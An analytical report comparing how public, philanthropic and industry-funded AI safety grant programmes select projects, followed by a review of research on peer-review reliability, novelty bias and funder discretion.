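None of Open Philanthropy's 21 topics is about robots, vehicles or power grids, the subjects of six of NSF's first 11 projects. Harvard's project on mathematical assurances for generative AI is the closest match, because Open Philanthropy also wanted theoretical grounds for trusting language models. Most of the other NSF winners would have had to apply with proposals outside the listed topics. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some such proposals but gave priority to those on its list.

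The dates could explain much of this difference, since Open Philanthropy published its list about two years after NSF's call. A fairer comparison is Good Ventures' $1 million award to Harvard for research on interpretability and controllability, made in January 2024, the month of NSF's second deadline. That award suggests an earlier interest in such topics, but it is only one grant.

The dates are a weaker explanation for how the calls treat security. Hendrycks and colleagues already included attacks on AI systems in their 2021 agenda, yet NSF excluded security research in 2023. Four of Open Philanthropy's eight favourite topics in 2025 were in its group on attacks and defences.

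Grants by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, are further evidence that the exclusion came from NSF rather than the donors. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* lists four projects under a programme that Open Philanthropy funded with $12 million. Three deal with attacks, including attempts to make a model ignore its safety training and the insertion of harmful examples into training data. NSF would probably have rejected much of this work as out of scope, and it could not have funded the project at ETH Zurich.

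Schmidt Sciences, a partner in the Alignment Project, also announced its own programme, AI Safety Science, in February 2025. By July, according to Schmidt Sciences, it had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects, or about $370,000 each. The announcement did not list the projects or say who chose them, so they cannot serve as a baseline for the UK awards. The programme suggests one reason a donor might accept someone else's selection process. If AISI rejected a project that Schmidt Sciences liked, Schmidt Sciences could fund it separately.

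### NSF's partnership with Amazon

NSF and Amazon each planned to spend about $10 million over three years on research into fairness in AI, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). NSF alone chose the projects, and Amazon paid its share separately. NSF (2019) told applicants that Amazon researchers might advise a winning team, but only with the team's consent, and that the team did not have to follow the advice.

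The partnership drew criticism as soon as NSF announced it. VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research* quoted Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington, who objected that Amazon could "piggyback" on NSF's respected peer review. Amazon could also examine a winning team's budget and negotiate terms before paying. Weber thought the company should simply give its money to NSF.

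In *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler accepted that companies should contribute to debates about AI, but he did not want them to keep their power to frame research on how their own systems affect society. He called for publicly funded organisations whose work is subject to peer review.

AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) printed NSF's reply in full. The agency repeated that Amazon had no role in selecting proposals and said the research would produce open tools, data and publications. It also told winning teams not to give Amazon information they did not intend to share widely.

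A later defence appeared in Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*. None of the grantees the author contacted had concerns about how NSF chose projects, but they had all won funding and so had little reason to complain. Brookings also disclosed that NSF and Amazon are among its donors.

NSF's reply addressed how proposals are selected, but Benkler was mainly worried about who frames the questions. In the call, NSF and Amazon said they wanted trustworthy AI systems that people would readily accept. Brookings pointed out that large technology companies would benefit enormously from greater public trust. A researcher who suspects that some decisions should not involve AI at all might have found that goal uncomfortable. There is no public evidence that Amazon wrote the passage, but a ban on voting would not have stopped it from doing so. The rules for the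 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme have the same gap.

Four years after Weber's complaint, Open Philanthropy gave NSF money to distribute, roughly as he had recommended, though it could also observe the review.

The fairness awards also help to explain why none of the first 11 safety projects used social science. The 13 fairness projects in the last round included an economic approach to fairness and a study of risk scores in juvenile justice, and some teams included social scientists (NSF, 2022). NSF's computing directorate was involved in both programmes, so it was evidently willing to fund such work. But NSF's social science directorate helped run the fairness programme, and that call asked for several disciplines. The safety projects therefore probably lacked social science more because of the safety call's scope and applicants than because of a general dislike of the subject at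 NSF.

### A safety fund paid for by AI companies

The AI Safety Fund had no government partner. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created it in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors, who together committed more than $10 million. The four companies, which had also founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, chose an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, to administer the fund. According to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, Meridian would be supported by an advisory committee that included experts from AI companies.

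Company experts could therefore advise a fund that paid for research on their employers' products. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited the money to studies of advanced models already in use. Meridian invited researchers to take part in that first round instead of holding an open competition.

The second round was closer to merit review. The AI Safety Fund's *Biosecurity AI Research* (2024) invited proposals for grants of $350,000 to $600,000 and listed eight criteria, including feasibility and technical qualifications. The fund described itself as independent of its funders and promised that criticism of them would not disqualify a proposal. It did not identify its evaluators or say who would make the final decision.

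Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported 11 grants worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Seven of the 11 recipients were not universities, whereas every winner in NSF's first round was a university or its research arm. Biosecurity applicants had submitted their proposals by 20 January 2025, so Meridian may have chosen some of the winners before it closed.

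The handover could eventually show how much an administrator influences review norms, because the donors stayed the same while the organisation in charge changed. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks. If it also gave up open competitions or published criteria, that would suggest the earlier practices came from Meridian. It has not announced such a change, and it could do so for other reasons, such as having less money left.

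### AISI with outside reviewers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offered Systemic Safety Grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting society and its infrastructure from AI-related risks. Two public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the assessment. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20.

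This nearly reverses the order in the Alignment Project, where AISI's own staff made most of the rejections. If 300 people applied for the systemic grants, outside reviewers made 218 of the 280 rejections, or 78 percent.

AISI had more freedom in the final decisions for the systemic scheme, because it funded only about one in four of the shortlisted applications. It did not say how closely it followed the panel's advice. If it took the 20 highest-ranked proposals, the panel in effect made the choice, but AISI could also have passed over strong proposals to get a wider mix of subjects. The winners included projects on court decisions, telecom networks and training for union workers.

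AISI showed in the systemic scheme that it could arrange outside review for hundreds of applications, so its use of Research Sponsors for the Alignment Project was a choice, though perhaps a practical one. The Alignment Project had more than twice as many applications, and its shortlist was due to be announced in about a week. Recruiting enough outside specialists in that time would have been difficult.

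### The AI Forge plan

NSF's newest partnership departs from its usual review process. In 2026, NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced AI Forge, a programme of university research on AI for national security. NSF said that AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies had helped decide on 15 research challenges. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a letter from DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge (2026), put the number of companies at eight. The challenges cover interpretability, control and resistance to attack. NSF had excluded security research from its 2023 call, so its partners or priorities had changed by 2026.

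According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, a forum of companies, universities and government bodies will identify, fund and manage the projects, and a non-profit will administer the forum. GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, writes in *About AI Forge* that Riverside Research is the administrator and sends applications to a Governing Council. The council invites some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners.

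None of these organisations names the council's members in its description of the programme. If company representatives can vote, private partners will have more formal power than Open Philanthropy had in the US call. If only officials can vote, companies will have influence mainly through the list of challenges. GovSignals lists no active projects yet, so there are no awards to compare.

### Who sets the review norms?

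The table includes the two main calls for comparison.

| Arrangement | Administrator | Reviewers | Final decision | Private partners' rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF | Outside experts | NSF | Observe the review and see proposal information |
| Alignment Project | AISI | Research Sponsors, then a panel | Selection board | May score applications by their own criteria |
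| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Open Philanthropy | Its own staff | Open Philanthropy | No partner |
| FAR.AI's grants | FAR.AI | Not stated; experts nominate candidates | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fairness in AI | NSF | Outside experts | NSF | Amazon signs its own agreements but cannot observe the review |
| AI Safety Fund | Meridian, then the Forum | Unnamed evaluators | Not stated | Company experts sit on the advisory committee |
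| Systemic Safety Grants | Two UK public funders | External reviewers, then a panel | AISI | No private partner |
| AI Forge | Riverside Research | Governing Council | Governing Council | Companies helped set the challenges; voting rights unclear |

The organisation that administers a call usually sets the review norms, whoever supplies the money. Open Philanthropy's grants are the best example. NSF awarded its share of that money through merit review, while FAR.AI considered only researchers whom trusted experts had nominated. When Open Philanthropy ran its own call, its staff decided what to fund. NSF also used its ordinary review process with two very different partners.

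AI Forge is the clearest exception, because Riverside Research handles the applications but the council chooses the projects. The Systemic Safety Grants are a partial exception, because two other public funders ran the review but AISI kept the final decision. The Alignment Project would also be an exception if any funder used its own scores to overrule the panel.

Donors may still get the kind of review they prefer under this pattern, because they can choose the administrator. Open Philanthropy, for example, could have read NSF's review rules before it offered the $5 million. A donor that wants academic credibility may go to NSF for its merit review, and one that wants speed may prefer an organisation like FAR.AI.

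Eight cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in country, subject, grant size and date. Only three clearly combine public and private money and have already produced awards: the Alignment Project and NSF's programmes with Amazon and with the two philanthropies. NSF administered two of those three, so the pattern among co-funded calls may largely reflect one agency's practices.

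## What studies of peer review and staff discretion show

The organisation that administers a call usually sets its review norms. That matters most if merit review and funder discretion would pick different projects from the same applications. Studies, mainly in medicine and energy, suggest that the selection method can change a large part of a portfolio. Changing the reviewers can also change it, even when the method stays the same.

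### How often reviewers agree

In a study published in 1981, two sociologists and a statistician repeated NSF's review by sending 150 proposals in chemistry, economics and physics to new reviewers. NSF had funded half of the proposals. The researchers concluded that a second, equally qualified group would have reversed perhaps 25 to 30 percent of NSF's decisions. Drawing lots would have reversed about 50 percent, so NSF's choices were roughly midway between perfect consistency and chance. A critic later complained that the published account left out crucial details. The proposals are also now more than 40 years old.

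Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on who read an application than on the research it proposed. Slides by Carnes and Pier (2017), *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was slightly below zero. A unanimous panel is therefore weak evidence that another panel would have chosen the same projects.

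The main weakness of this experiment is its sample. NIH had eventually funded every application in it, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains, so reviewers had to separate the excellent from the good, which is the hardest part of the job. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 percent of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the best ones. But agreement was also low on every official criterion when 412 scientists reviewed a wider sample of 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement between reviewers of these European Union grants, even before they met to discuss their scores.

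*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses the newest large dataset, 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It measures reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from reviewers or circumstances. The funders averaged between 0.50 and 0.65, below a common standard for good reliability of 0.75.

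Adding reviewers makes an average score more reliable. If one reviewer's score has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers' scores has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The table applies this formula to three estimates of single-reviewer reliability that Hesselberg and colleagues cite from earlier research.

| Source of the estimate | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers | Ten reviewers | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
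|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, lowest | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 15 |
| A Norwegian funder | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 8 |
| NSF, highest | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 6 |

All of these estimates fall short of the standard with three reviews, which was the low end of NSF's usual range when it ran the safety programme. They are lower still with two reviews, NSF's newer minimum. The NSF estimates come from an early study, so they are only a rough guide to the 2023 and 2024 competitions.

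### Do panels penalise new ideas?

Coefficient Giving argues that committees filter out unusual proposals. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) tested a version of this claim at a medical research university. The researchers recruited 142 faculty members to evaluate 150 submissions, which they assigned at random. Agencies normally match proposals with specialists, so a harsh score could reflect either the proposal or the match, and random assignment separates the two.

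The team counted an idea as novel if its keywords had rarely appeared together in earlier research, and reviewers systematically marked such ideas down. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals in their own specialism, which fell by about 30 places in a ranking of the 150 proposals, according to Times Higher Education. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, called the penalty for high novelty "comparable in size". A proposal that fell from 10th place to 40th out of 150 would be eliminated if the call shortlisted 13 percent of applications, as AISI did. But an unusual combination of keywords can also describe a bad idea, so the reviewers may have been right to give lower scores. The experiment took place at a single university.

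Reviewers may object to risk more than to originality. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, participants rated versions of the same mock material on a scale where 1 is best. The control version averaged 1.95 for overall impact, and a version with a risky method averaged 3.49. Innovation scores barely changed, from 2.08 to 2.33. Participants evidently doubted that the risky method would work, which is a reasonable concern for a reviewer.

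Averaging reviewers' scores adds to the problem. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that agencies typically rely on a simple average, while novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores. On a five-point scale where 5 is best, a proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 1 averages 3.7 and loses to one with three 4s. Discussion may give the critic more influence. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments with 369 evaluators, who were more likely to lower their scores after seeing criticism than to raise them after seeing praise.

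### Whether scores predict results

Novelty penalties would matter less if peer review still identified the most productive research. Records of 137,215 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008 provide some evidence that it does. After controlling for the applicant's publications, career stage, previous grants and institution, a grant with a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) received 15 percent fewer citations on average. The same difference in score was associated with 19 percent fewer papers in the top 1 percent by citations.

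This counts against the view that panels dislike bold work, since panels that avoided such work should be bad at spotting the most influential projects. It doesn't refute that view, because the records cover only grants that NIH funded and would omit any brilliant proposal it rejected.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed 102,740 of these grants and emphasised instead that scores predicted performance at the very top but not for most grants. The two results are compatible because citations vary so much between grants. The average grant received 291 citations, so a 15 percent difference is about 44, but the standard deviation was 574. A pattern that is clear across 100,000 grants can therefore be almost useless for choosing between two of them. This limit is relevant to NSF's safety programme, which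 was to fund about 18 projects in all.

### When staff override the reviewers

The best evidence on discretion comes from ARPA-E, which funds high-risk energy technology for the US Department of Energy. Its programme directors typically serve for three years. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (National Academies, 2017) explains that the law gives them "significant discretion" in recommending projects, so they don't have to follow reviewers' scores. ARPA-E collects outside reviews of every proposal, so researchers can compare what the directors chose with what the reviewers preferred.

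*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined 1,216 proposals to ARPA-E from 2009 to 2015. Of 165 completed projects, 55 percent would have missed out if ARPA-E had funded the proposals with the highest average scores. If the directors had chosen at random, that figure would have been about 69 percent. Their choices were therefore somewhat related to the scores, but the portfolio was very different from the one that ranking would have produced.

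Directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, even if another gave a low score. Among proposals with the same average score, they tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed, although this result lost statistical significance when proposals with fewer than three reviews were excluded. They were also more likely to fund work that reviewers called "creative". In interviews, several directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments. Some gave less weight to reviewers whose field was far from the subject or who were known for harsh marking. They also wanted a range of technical approaches, which a reviewer who sees only a few proposals cannot judge.

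The projects that directors chose despite low scores did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial progress, but projects with an especially low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. These are early measures, and an agency that seeks rare successes may wait decades for them. Goldstein and Kearney also could not observe what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved. The paper discloses that Kearney is an investor with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

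ARPA-E's 55 percent probably overstates the difference between funder discretion and merit review as NSF practises it. Goldstein and Kearney compared the directors' choices with a mechanical ranking, but NSF's programme officers don't have to follow reviewers' ratings either. A comparison with NSF would need data on how often its officers depart from those ratings.

NIH staff override reviewers much less often. About 1 percent of the funded grants in the NIH records had scores in the worse half of the range, and NIH probably funded them as exceptions. Within this small group, grants with worse scores received more citations. The staff may have been good at spotting overlooked projects, but they might do worse choosing half the portfolio than making a few careful exceptions.

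### Favouritism and the means to detect it

Discretion can also help people whom staff already know or find easy to trust. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* reports that NIH made exceptions for applications ranked between the 35th and 59th percentiles, funding about 119 with white lead investigators and none with Black lead investigators.

This striking contrast could be due to chance. Black investigators submit about 1.5 percent of NIH applications. If they had received the same share of exceptions, NIH would have made about two for them, and chance alone would produce zero roughly one time in six. This calculation assumes that Black applicants make up the same share of applications in this range as they do overall. If their share in this range was larger, chance would be less likely to produce zero.

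Replacing staff with outside experts doesn't remove favouritism. Goldstein and Kearney cite complaints about "old boy" networks among reviewers, and Fang and colleagues mention a statistical model of 18,959 NIH applications in which reviewer bias influenced as much as a quarter of funding decisions.

Peer review leaves better records than staff discretion. Researchers could find NIH's exceptions because they had reviewers' scores to compare them with. ARPA-E, an agency known for discretion, sends even its short first-stage applications to outside reviewers, so it has independent opinions on file from the start. AISI's published rules required no outside opinion at its first stage, where most applications failed. If its Research Sponsors favoured people they knew, or took unusual care to avoid doing so, an outsider would have nothing to compare their choices with.

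The evidence that reviewers mark down novel or risky proposals is fairly strong, because some of it comes from experiments. There is much weaker evidence that staff discretion produces better research, but ARPA-E shows that it can produce a different portfolio, and that alone makes the choice of method important in a co-funded call.

### What carries over to AI safety

Disagreement between reviewers probably occurs in AI safety calls too. Hesselberg and colleagues found that only 3 percent of disagreement arose because some reviewers were consistently more prone to it than others. Most of it depended on the particular application or had no identifiable cause. Reviewers whom funders had chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members. Recruiting better specialists may therefore not make decisions on AI safety much more consistent. Clearer criteria and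 more structured forms, such as the four headings that NSF required, might help a little.

AI safety also has fewer experts than medicine. A funder that wanted eight or more reviews of every proposal would soon have to use reviewers who had applied themselves, worked with an applicant or received money from one of the partners. Excluding them all would leave reviewers from neighbouring fields, who might be fairer to individual applicants but know less about which problems researchers have already solved.

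A harder problem is that AI safety researchers disagree about which problems matter. Adding reviewers can cancel out random errors but not a lasting disagreement between two schools of thought. Suppose specialists in language models give a project on deceptive models 5 out of 5 and a project on safe drones 2, while control engineers do the reverse. A panel of two engineers and one language model specialist would favour the drone project by an average score of 4 to 3. With two specialists and one engineer, the deception project would win by the same margin. Whoever picks the reviewers therefore decides the result, even though each reviewer scores consistently. In the US call that person was an NSF programme officer. AISI has not said who picked the panel for the UK call.

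Measures of success are the hardest part of these studies to apply to AI safety. Citations and patents are imperfect measures even in medicine, and a paper that makes AI systems more capable may collect many citations without making them safer. The most valuable safety research might prevent an accident, but nobody can observe an accident that didn't happen. A study like Goldstein and Kearney's could compare which AI safety projects each method selects, but it would be hard to determine which selection was better.

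### Two predictions for a joint call

If funder discretion shaped the awards, they should include more proposals with both an enthusiastic reviewer and a critical one than a ranking by average score would select. NSF has the ratings to test this for the US call, and AISI presumably has them for the 101 full proposals its panel assessed, but neither has published them.

Even with the ratings, about 18 awards or 101 proposals might reveal only a very large effect, since Goldstein and Kearney had 1,216 proposals and still found a fragile link with disagreement. A positive result would also leave open whose discretion was responsible, because public officials can back divisive projects too. In the UK call, if the projects a private partner funded had more divided reviews than those the government funded, the partner's preferences would be a likelier explanation. Testing that would require AISI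 to disclose who funded each project.

The second prediction is that, if staff favour people they know, applicants with earlier ties to AISI's researchers had a larger advantage at shortlisting, where Research Sponsors chose, than at the panel stage, which excluded those sponsors. Ties could include joint papers, earlier grants or attendance at the same small workshops.

Public records can show some of these ties for the winners, but only AISI's files could show how many unsuccessful applicants had them. Even if applicants with ties succeeded more often, the reason might be that they were stronger researchers or understood the subject better. To check that, AISI could remove the names from a random sample of shortlisted and rejected expressions of interest and ask outside experts to judge them again.
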